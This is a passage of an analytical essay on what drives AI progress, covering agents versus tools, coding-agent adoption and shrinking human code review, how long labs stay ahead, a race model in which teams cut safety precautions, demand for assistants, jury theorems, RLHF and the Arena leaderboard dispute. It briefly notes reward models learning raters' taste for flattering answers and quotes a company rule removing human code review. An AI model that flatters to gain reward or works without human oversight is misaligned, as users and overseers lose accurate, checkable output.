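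Gwern illustrates where this leads with chess played by teams of humans and computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later they picked among the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, human errors, even misplaced mouse clicks, increasingly decided who lost.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An AI system that can choose actions can also choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to try next. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games, but became superhuman only by playing against itself. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decide just to give an answer. As he acknowledges, this assumes that the agent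 has enough data to learn when not to act. It also doesn't account for companies that may prefer a tool because it can't delete their files.

Much of Gwern's evidence dates from before 2020, so the agents now on sale are a fair test of the argument. They have spread quickly in programming. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes to agents 225.8 million contributions made by 1 December 2026 on the public part of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by the end of the study period, according to the company's own labels. Other professions have been slower. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 researchers in February and March, found that 81% had tried chatbots but only 20% had adopted coding agents.

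The people using agents still matter. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, sessions went better when users understood the problem better, whether or not they had trained as programmers. Today's human-agent teams are therefore at an earlier stage than the chess teams of 2007.

The claim about intelligence has also held up reasonably well. Language models got most of their general ability by predicting a fixed collection of text, the kind of training Gwern associates with tools. But progress sped up after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Companies train these models by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. According to Epoch AI, the top ECI score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without such reasoning. Reasoning may not explain the whole difference, because companies may also have put more of their computing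 and best staff into reasoning models.

Gwern writes that agents might spread slowly because of law, fear of rare disasters, and the danger that a hacker could take over a whole fleet of machines. He also cites Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. Programming has so far been evidence against this, but it suits agents unusually well because programmers can undo most mistakes.

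### When people can't keep up

The company with the doubling target hit the bottleneck that Gwern described. He et al. found that pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company mostly made up the difference with automated review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
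| A human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI system reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is weak evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because reversals don't capture security holes or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. Pull requests written by AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same authors.

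Some companies have gone further and ruled out human code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Other developers insist that a person has to stay accountable for every change. If companies without human review prove faster and no less reliable, their rivals will be under pressure to copy them. A few expensive failures could instead push companies to keep human review.

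Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for the same bottleneck in data on AI use by more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Autocomplete, which suggests the next few words or lines of code, led developers to save 40% more code changes. The cumulative rise was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. But much of the gain disappeared between writing code and releasing finished software.

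Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to weak links, and estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which is low enough to limit the gains severely. If coding made up half the effort behind a release, the weak-link formula implies that free and unlimited coding would raise releases by 26%, or by 71% if coding made up four-fifths of the effort. A software firm therefore gains little from a model that only writes code faster, and will pay more for one that can test and review.

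Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps in four large app marketplaces but no rise in total use, so more releases don't necessarily bring more customers. This resembles the example of the two firms, which compete for the same users with more software. Firms may keep paying for AI under those conditions because each fears falling behind, but they will not get much extra revenue from customers to fund it.

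### How long a laboratory stays ahead

An AI model rarely stays in first place for long. GPT-4 led the ECI for almost a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, 17 more models had taken the lead by June 2026, holding it for a median of about seven weeks. The table shows the six longest leads and the model that ended each one, based on the dates in Epoch AI's data.

| Model | Reached the top | Days in the lead | Overtaken by |
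|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 352 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 98 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | September 2024 | 96 | o1 (OpenAI) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | 84 | o1-mini (OpenAI) |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 61 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) |
| o3-pro (OpenAI) | June 2025 | 58 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |

Three of the six models lost first place to a newer model from the same company. OpenAI held the lead for about seven months in 2025, from o3 in April until Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November, and replaced its own best model three times in that period. It may have kept replacing its models because Google and Anthropic were close behind, or simply because customers will pay for a better model, but the record of leads doesn't show which.

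Many of the leads are also too small to measure reliably. Scores rise 14 points a year, so seven weeks of progress adds about two points. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, and each score has an uncertainty range more than ten points wide. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, and says several leads would last somewhat longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

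If a laboratory stopped improving its model, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would soon catch up. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. After that long without improvement, a company would be trying to charge for something its customers could get for little more than the cost of running it.

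Leads over rivals have been short while ECI scores have risen linearly. Competition may have been necessary to maintain that pace, but the index shows no sign that it has made progress keep speeding up.

### A model of the race

A laboratory with rivals close behind may be tempted to skip precautions. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model this as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

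A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large µ means skill matters much more than risk-taking.

Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the cut adds d to the risk of disaster. The team stops cutting when the gain and the loss are equal:

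s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

An extra rival doesn't change how much a cut improves a team's chance of winning. It does make the team less likely to win in the first place, so the team has less to lose from building a dangerous AI. With e = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
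| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More rivals can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters enough to the outcome. The weak teams take the risks, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

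The winning score can serve as a rough measure of speed, although the teams choose their precautions rather than their speed. When nobody's capability is known and e = 1 and µ = 2, the average winning score rises from 0.33 with two teams to 1.27 with five. About two-thirds of the increase comes from dropping precautions, and the rest occurs because the best of five teams is usually more capable than the best of two.

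This model holds capability fixed, so a team can't respond to a rival by buying more chips or hiring better researchers, which is much of how laboratories compete. The model therefore can't show whether more rivals would lead to more investment, and it probably exaggerates how much of the extra speed comes from cutting back on safety.

Laboratories today are closest to the case where everyone's capability is known, since each can test its rivals' released models. In that case, the leader's level of precautions equals its lead in capability divided by e, so a narrow lead means few precautions. But no single point has decided the real contest so far. A laboratory that loses first place can regain it a few months later, so losing matters less than in the model, which leaves more room for precautions or an agreement to slow down.

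That could change if laboratories came to believe that one advance would decide the competition. Fisher and Severini point out that belief in transformative AI itself creates pressure to be first. They suggest adding a "competition explosion" to the intelligence and speed explosions that Chalmers described. To act on this pressure, a laboratory only needs to think that its rivals might believe the advance would be decisive.

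### Shared discoveries and near-identical models

Laboratories also help one another, mostly unintentionally, when researchers change employers, read each other's papers and use the same software. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that this sharing could make progress self-amplifying across the field even if no single laboratory's progress is self-amplifying on its own.

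If every gain in a laboratory's research ability leads to a further gain there 0.7 times as large, the gains shrink each round, from 1 to 0.7 to 0.49. Now suppose a gain at either of two such laboratories also produces one 0.4 times as large at the other. If both start with a gain of 1, each gains 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 in the next round and 1.21 in the one after. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Fierce competition could lower the 0.4, because a laboratory that fears its rivals has good reason to stop publishing.

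Once the leading models are nearly equal, their makers may also stop competing mainly on ability. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist Brad DeLong discusses a claim that the top model's lead over other models has shrunk from 26% to 6%. If that is right, he argues, models are becoming a commodity, and the money will go to firms that build useful systems around a customer's own data. The percentages mean little because the ECI's zero point is arbitrary, but the near-tie between GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 supports the general point.

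Market shares already differ far more than scores do. Claude Code accounts for 83% of the agent contributions that Amplifying counted on public GitHub. That figure exaggerates its dominance, because the count uses different units for different agents and covers only public work. But if it's roughly right, a small difference in general ability doesn't explain who wins customers. Habit, price and how well a product fits into people's work probably matter more.

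A laboratory in that position may earn more by cutting its price or getting its model into widely used office software than by training a stronger one. Lower prices leave less profit to pay for the next training run, although researchers looking for cheaper ways to run a model can also find ways to make training more efficient.

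## The demand for capable assistants

People may ask a general assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT about a rash, paste in a draft eulogy or request a holiday plan, whereas a company that builds AI into office software knows roughly what its users will ask for. The general assistant's developer can't predict which abilities the next request will need, and a user who gets a bad answer may take later requests to a rival. The developer therefore has a reason to improve the model at nearly everything.

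### What one request takes

A couple with two children might write to their assistant, "Get us moved to Bristol before school starts, and don't let it cost too much." The work might go like this.

| What the assistant has to do | Ability this needs |
|---|---|
| Find out what "too much" means, and whether the parents would pay more for a shorter commute | Interpreting a vague goal |
| Allow for a child who uses a wheelchair and a lease that requires two months' notice | Knowing the family's situation and remembering it for months |
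| Realise that the school wants proof of address, so the family needs a home before it can apply | Planning steps that depend on one another |
| Search listings, write to letting agents, compare removal firms and pay a deposit | Using tools, and spotting a fraudulent listing |
| Find another home when the landlord withdraws after the family has given notice on the old one | Noticing that a plan has failed and repairing it |
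| Decide whether to accept a flat that costs £100 a month more than agreed | Judging when to act and when to ask |

Hardly any of these abilities are specific to moving house. They would also help an assistant organise a funeral or a scientific conference, so a company building only a moving assistant would have to give it most of the abilities of a general one. A gap in one ability can also make the others useless. An assistant that knows tenancy law perfectly but forgets about the wheelchair may rent a third-floor flat without a lift.

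None of it requires superhuman AI, since a competent person with enough free time can arrange a move.

### Why small errors matter on long tasks

The move might take a hundred steps, counting each message, search, form and payment. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and a single failure ruins the task, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
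|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Raising an assistant's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to its score on a test of single steps, but it raises success on a 100-step task from 37% to 90%. The task length at which the assistant succeeds half the time goes from 69 steps to 693. Cutting errors tenfold therefore lets people hand over tasks about ten times as long.

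This can create customers suddenly. If a successful move saves the family $500 worth of time and a botched one costs them $2,000, using the assistant makes sense only if it succeeds more than 80% of the time. With 99% reliability per step, the family would lose $1,085 on average. With 99.9%, it would gain $262. Another tenfold cut in errors would raise the gain to $475, but the one after that would add only about $22. Once an assistant is reliable enough for a task, further demand for reliability has to come from longer tasks or from tasks where mistakes cost more.

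Assistants can do better on real tasks than the formula predicts, because they can correct some of their mistakes. An assistant that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine in ten of its errors does as well as one that gets 99.9% right and repairs none. A company could get this improvement by using a stronger model, having a second model check the work, or asking the user to approve the important steps.

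Repetition can help too. Out of five independent attempts with a 37% chance each, at least one succeeds about 90% of the time. This works for a computer program, because a user can test each version and throw away the failures, but the family can give notice on its home only once. Errors also often aren't independent. GPT-5 failed every time on some of METR's tasks, and more attempts wouldn't have helped. Demand for a stronger model, rather than more checking, should be greatest where mistakes are hard to undo or where the current model keeps making the same ones.

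### What people ask for

Most requests in the available data are much simpler than a family move. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify messages sent on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. Many of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which gave them access to data that outsiders can't see. In nearly 80% of conversations, people wanted practical guidance, information or help with writing. The share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%. According to National Review, about 10% of messages asked for tutoring or teaching and only 4.2% concerned programming.

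Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages by what the user wanted. "Asking" means seeking information or advice, "doing" means requesting output such as a text or a piece of code, and "expressing" covers messages with neither aim. The blog post *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025) gives these shares:

| | Asking | Doing | Expressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 49% | 40% | 11% |
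| Work messages | 35% | 56% | 9% |

Even at work, much of what people ask ChatGPT to do is modest. According to Harvard's summary of the study, writing accounts for 40% of work messages, and in about two-thirds of those, users ask ChatGPT to change existing text.

These figures are good evidence that people want help with many kinds of tasks, but weak evidence that they want an assistant to carry out long ones. Someone who asks for advice about a move still carries out all the steps themselves. The figures may understate demand for long tasks, because people tend not to request what they expect to fail and the data end before agents became widespread. The data also exclude business accounts, so the small share for programming doesn't conflict with the heavy spending on coding agents.

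*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) found similar uses in a March 2026 survey of 1,908 American users. Of these, 84% used AI to seek information, 55% for practical guidance, 54% for writing and 40% for technical help. These are shares of people, so the 40% isn't comparable with the 4.2% of messages about programming. Nearly half used AI for work, and 12% estimated that it supported more than half of their work.

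ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and by July 2025 about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it, according to Chatterji and colleagues. Duke's Fuqua School of Business reported in *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?* that in 2025 more than 700 million weekly users were sending over 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite survey data in which the share of US adults using generative AI rose from 45% in August 2024 to 56% in November 2025, but by only one percentage point in the last three months of that period. If the number of users stops growing in the US, revenue can still rise through heavier use, higher prices or advertising.

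### What an assistant is worth to its users

To estimate the value of chatbots, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked each respondent whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. The shares of people who refused each amount form a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average value.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
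|---|---|---|
| Average value per user per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Estimated users in the US | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total value per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The estimated rise of almost 50% in total value is probably too high. The 2025 user count uses a 48% adoption rate from early in the year, months before the July survey. With the 55% rate recorded in August, the 2025 total would be about $133 billion and the rise from there about 29%. Nearly all of that rise would come from users valuing the tools more rather than from new users.

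The value is also unevenly spread. Half of users would give up every chatbot for a month for less than $12, so a company couldn't charge them much. Because the average is so much higher than the median, the other half must account for at least 95% of the total. People who used AI regularly had a median value $37 a month higher than infrequent users, the largest difference the survey found. A company that wants more revenue from consumers therefore has a strong reason to turn occasional users into regular ones, and one way to do that is to build an assistant that can handle more kinds of request.

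Respondents never had to give anything up, so their answers may differ from how they would act. But 12% refused even $500, and the average leaves out any value above that amount. The estimates far exceed worldwide consumer revenue in 2025, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues put at $14.2 billion, based on a July 2025 forecast. An earlier article by Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), estimated a value of $97 billion to Americans in 2024, compared with about $7 billion in US revenue.

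It is less clear that people will pay for a stronger model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find the higher valuations unsurprising because models improved between the surveys, but users may also have formed habits or found new uses for abilities the models already had. Users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not differ significantly in how much they valued AI. Some people may also prefer a cheaper or friendlier model to a more capable one.

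### Obedient tools instead of minds

People could want better assistants without wanting anything like an independent mind. In *Three arguments against the singularity*, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross (2011) used this point to argue that superhuman AI is unlikely. Vinge's route to it requires AI of human ability, which Stross thought few people would have a practical reason to build. Human intelligence grew out of the human body and lasted because it helped our ancestors survive. Much of what came with it, such as laziness, unstable moods and motives of its own, is of no use to someone who buys a machine to do work. Stross didn't want a self-driving car that argued about where to go. A conscious machine would also raise the question of whether switching it off was murder, which might lead society to restrict research.

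Stross also described a way to make AI obedient, based on an idea from the writer Karl Schroeder. An AI system's sense of self could be centred on the person it serves, so that it would perceive that person's needs as its own. It would then have no competing interests and no wish to make itself more intelligent for its own ends. Stross expected machines to become increasingly attentive, but with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain", and he predicted no AI-driven exponential growth of any kind.

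But Stross also wanted machines that understand people's motivations and can take hints. These abilities are much of what the family needs from its assistant, and they take considerable intelligence. A lack of personal motives doesn't limit how well a machine can plan or reason.

One reader of the essay raised a traditional counterargument based on "AI-complete" problems. A machine might need consciousness and a will of its own to understand language, drive a car or play chess, so people who wanted those services would have to build such a machine. The reader thought this increasingly unlikely, since computers had already done half of these things without being conscious. That supports Stross's view that people can have useful machines without independent minds. But it also weakens his case against superhuman AI, because machines can gain abilities without the human traits that nobody wants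 to build.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Stross on Singularity*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the differences between AI and humans are little help in predicting when AI will appear or how fast it will improve. A company can order an obedient AI system to design a better one, so an intelligence explosion doesn't require an AI with its own goal of improving itself.

Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, wrote that very little work on strong AI was happening because there was little reason to do it, and asked who would want a car with its own opinions. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, replied that people do want initiative. They expect a car to find a faster route and avoid an accident, and they expect a customer-service agent to weigh the customer's satisfaction against the cost. These examples show that a tool may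 need a good deal of independence to be useful, but not that anyone wants it to choose its own goals, since in each case people set the goals. Hertling also asked a conference audience who would like Data, the android from *Star Trek*, as a friend, and more than half raised their hands.

### Many bounded services instead of one agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes that many separate systems could meet the demand for AI, a model he calls comprehensive AI services. Each service performs a task with a limited scope and a definite end, and may do it far better than any human. For example, a translation system could draw on deep knowledge of history and chemistry but still only translate.

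Drexler argues that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single service needs every ability. Customers will keep wanting new services, and developing them requires a general capacity, but development tools can provide that capacity without being part of the products. A single agent that contains all these abilities and rewrites itself would therefore offer customers nothing extra, and it would be harder to build and test. With separate services, engineers can test each part, compare rival versions and have one system check another. Such checks could supply some of the reliability that long tasks need without a stronger model at every step.

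For the family's move, separate services could search for homes, apply to schools and book a removal firm. But one of them would still have to turn "don't let it cost too much" into instructions for the others, and account for how losing the flat would affect the school application. Drexler includes a service that coordinates the others and acts as the user's single point of contact. That coordinator would need most of the abilities in the table, so the demand for general ability remains.

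Drexler expects AI's abilities to keep rising. He writes that the "C" in his term CAIS (comprehensive AI services) is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI (artificial general intelligence). He also expects these services to speed up AI research. If AI can eventually speed up every human task, that includes the parts of AI research that people still do, and the resulting tools can speed up the next round. Improvement would then build on itself across many tools, even if no single system modified itself. Drexler thinks people will probably build AGI agents too unless someone actively prevents it, because many want to and advanced services would make it easier.

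His prediction about the form of AI has been partly right. He described developers combining relatively narrow systems into broader ones, but a single model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions. Companies still adapt such a model to particular jobs through extra training, instructions and tools, so customers may buy a service that looks narrow but runs on a general model.

Demand could still hold AI back if customers wanted nothing better than a good human helper. Families moving house may want no more than that, but a patient whose illness no doctor can identify wants a better answer than the best specialist can give. If both use the same model, the family may also benefit from improvements the patient pays for. Nobody has measured how much people would pay for answers beyond human ability. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked only how much money people would accept to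 give up tools they already had.

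## Knowledge checked by many people

Someone with an undiagnosed illness usually can't tell whether an AI assistant's answer is right, but may trust it more if many other people have checked it. Wikipedia's editors correct each other's articles, programmers on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow vote on each other's answers, and users of AI models rate what the models write. AI companies train new models on this checked knowledge. The new models then produce more text that needs checking, so better models can increase the demand for it. This cycle drives AI progress only if people keep checking and their checks are good enough to learn from.

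### Why a majority can be right more often than its members

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 why pooling judgements can work. His result, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes as the first and simplest jury theorem, concerns a majority vote between two options. It assumes that each judge is right more than half the time and that the judges are independent, so that one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

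If three judges are each independently right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. This rises to 83.7% with five judges and 92.2% with eleven, and it approaches 100% as the group grows. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and adding more judges lowers that further.

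Real judges are rarely independent. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that jurors see the same evidence, which may be misleading. If a witness lies convincingly, a thousand jurors may do no better than one. However large the jury, the majority's accuracy can only approach the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

A simple model shows how much this reduces accuracy. Suppose that all the judges share one verdict in a fraction c of cases and decide independently in the rest, and that each judge is right 70% of the time in both kinds of case. The correlation between any two judges' errors is then c, and a majority of three is right with probability 0.784 − 0.084c.

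| Correlation between judges' errors | Three judges | A very large crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | nearly 100% |
| 0.2 | 76.7% | 94% |
| 0.77 | 71.9% | 77% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% |

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, while 0.2 is typical of human forecasters. Forecasts aren't yes-or-no verdicts, so the table is only a rough guide, but it suggests that asking three AI models adds little to asking one.

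Tests on other tasks gave similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more errors. Dietrich and Spiekermann argued in *Jury Theorems* (2016) that competence and independence are fundamentally in tension among human voters, and something similar seems to happen with AI. A company that replaces a crowd of people with a crowd of models therefore can't expect the same gain.

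### Networks of people as superhuman minds

Vinge thought that a crowd connected by computers might itself become superhuman. In a 1993 essay, he called this approach intelligence amplification and considered it probably much easier than building AI from scratch, because the hardest problems of building a mind "have already been solved" in humans. He suggested local networks that would make a team more effective than its members, and said that the Internet, as a combined human and machine tool, was advancing fastest of all the projects he proposed. Vinge (2006) later called the Internet a "creativity machine" made up of computers, the connections between them and millions of people.

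In a talk, Vinge (2005) described humanity as "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". He hoped that amplification would let many thoughtful people keep up with events as a singularity approached, and perhaps have some control over them. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* makes the more modest claim, based on a preliminary look at the evidence, that groups often outperform individuals of similar average intelligence.

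Much of a group's advantage comes from dividing up work, which Condorcet's theorem doesn't cover. No Wikipedia editor could write the whole encyclopedia, but each can correct the articles they know about. This makes a group superhuman in breadth, but doesn't obviously make it accelerate. Good's machine could design a better machine, whereas a network of people grows mainly by adding people, and the number of people is limited. AI agents could join in almost unlimited numbers and take on separate tasks, but they would add much less by checking each other's work, because they share so many errors.

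### How human ratings train models

AI companies use people's judgements most directly in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI did this with GPT-3, a model that had learned to predict text but often ignored what users asked for. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. From these rankings OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r such that

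probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that 73% of raters will prefer A. OpenAI then adjusted the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Using what it learned from the ratings, the reward model can score millions of answers that no person will ever read.

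After training on these ratings, a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) produced answers that raters preferred to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The small model was much better at giving people what they asked for, though it hadn't learned more about the world. This kind of training can make a model more useful, and more likely to attract paying customers, without making it much more intelligent.

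The reward model also learns the raters' mistakes. If raters tend to prefer long or flattering answers, training will produce more such answers. Hiring more raters averages out random mistakes but not a preference they share.

### Public rankings and the dispute over Arena

People also rate finished models on public comparison sites. The best known, Arena, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor enters a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses these votes to estimate each model's score, with essentially the same formula as the reward model. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes. Arena is an unusually open check on companies' claims because visitors can ask new questions every day. A high rank also brings publicity, which gives companies a reason to improve their models or find other ways to raise their scores.

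In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that a few large companies were doing the latter. They examined data on two million comparisons and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models. If a company tests many variants and publishes only the best score, part of that score is luck. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on the site.

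To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The margins of error overlapped in both tests. In a simulation, the gains from private testing were much larger, but the paper is inconsistent about their size, giving about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

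Arena replied that the simulation's numbers did not describe its site, because Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. Arena calculated that testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. An 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of votes. Arena also said that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024 and applied to every company. It nevertheless promised to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel.

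Arena is probably right that luck alone adds little in the long run. If the margins in Cohere's test are 95% intervals, picking the best of 27 identical models would add only about 20 points, and new votes would remove most of that gain. But a company can also pick the variant whose style voters like best, and that advantage will remain as new votes come in. The programmer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first replies on social media didn't address this, and that hiding the losing scores encourages companies to game the ranking.

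Singh and colleagues and Arena also disagreed about who benefits from visitors' data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of it. Arena objected that open models had a share of 40.9%, not 8.8%, but the two sides were counting different models. The 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding the paper's 29.7% for other models that anyone can download gives about 39%.

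Singh and colleagues also trained a model on different mixtures of data. When Arena data made up 70% of the mixture instead of none, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on Arena's requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena noted that an AI judge, not people, marks that test. The same data brought little benefit on other tasks. This may be the more important result, because it suggests that a company can climb a popular ranking without making its model much better at anything else.

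Surge AI checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. This is weak evidence for the exact figure, because Surge AI chose and marked the sample itself and sells human ratings, which compete with free ones. In one example, voters preferred an answer with an invented quotation from *The Wizard of Oz*, which shows how a crowd can reward a confident mistake when few voters check it.

### Fewer public questions and fewer visits

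While companies want more human judgements, some of the largest public sources are shrinking. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives these counts from a public database:

| Month | New questions on Stack Overflow | Fall from the peak |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 | |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's launch) | 109,120 | 47% |
| December 2024 | 17,915 | 91% |
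| December 2025 | 4,166 | 98% |
| September 2026 | 969 | 99.5% |

Questions on Stack Overflow were already falling by about 7% a year on average before ChatGPT launched. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* notes that many users blame hostile moderators. But questions fell by 84% in the 25 months after the launch, and hostile moderation alone can hardly explain that drop.

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, tried to separate ChatGPT's effect from the older decline. They compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, where ChatGPT was harder to use, and with mathematics forums, where it was less helpful. The comparison attributes a 16% fall in weekly posts to ChatGPT in the first months. The fall was larger for programming languages with more training data, which suggests that people left where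 the models could already answer them.

The lost questions may therefore be the ones least useful to models. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) examined more than two million questions from 2020 to 2025 and found that easy questions fell sharply, mainly on topics with plenty of data, while difficult ones became more common. Stack Overflow says, in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), that developers now ask more advanced questions and visit the site to verify AI answers. But the site gets fewer than a thousand questions a month, so the number of difficult ones is still small even if their share has grown.

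New software is a harder case because when a library changes, somebody has to discover that the old solution no longer works. On Stack Overflow that correction was public, but in a conversation with an AI assistant, as Cornelißen points out, it stays in one person's chat history. The assistant's developer may be able to learn from the chat if its terms allow, but other companies and the public can't. Models can also learn from manuals and from running the code, but nobody knows yet how much that will make up for the missing public corrections.

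Wikipedia's decline is much smaller. In 2025, human visits were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024, according to *Wikimedia Enterprise signe des accords payants*. The Wikimedia Foundation's *The New Era of Wikimedia Traffic* (2026) confirms that human readership is falling, mainly because fewer people arrive from search engines, but says that changes in how it detects automated visits make the exact size of the decline uncertain. One cause is the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. A University of Washington paper, described in Southern's *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (2026), found that these summaries cut search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5%, though Google disputes that measure.

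Readers matter because some of them become editors or donors. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Global Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the total number of active editors is still falling, with particularly steep drops in new accounts. In January 2026 the foundation announced agreements under which Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Perplexity and Mistral AI pay for faster, larger-scale access to Wikipedia's 65 million articles. Google had signed up in 2022. The prices are secret. The money can pay for servers and staff, but the agreements don't give the volunteers who write the articles any new reason to do so.

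### When public text runs out

Even if nobody stopped writing, AI companies could use text faster than people produce it. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the usable stock of public human text is equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens, plausibly between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and for training on the same text several times. It projected that companies would reach this limit between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if they train smaller models on extra text to make them cheaper to run.

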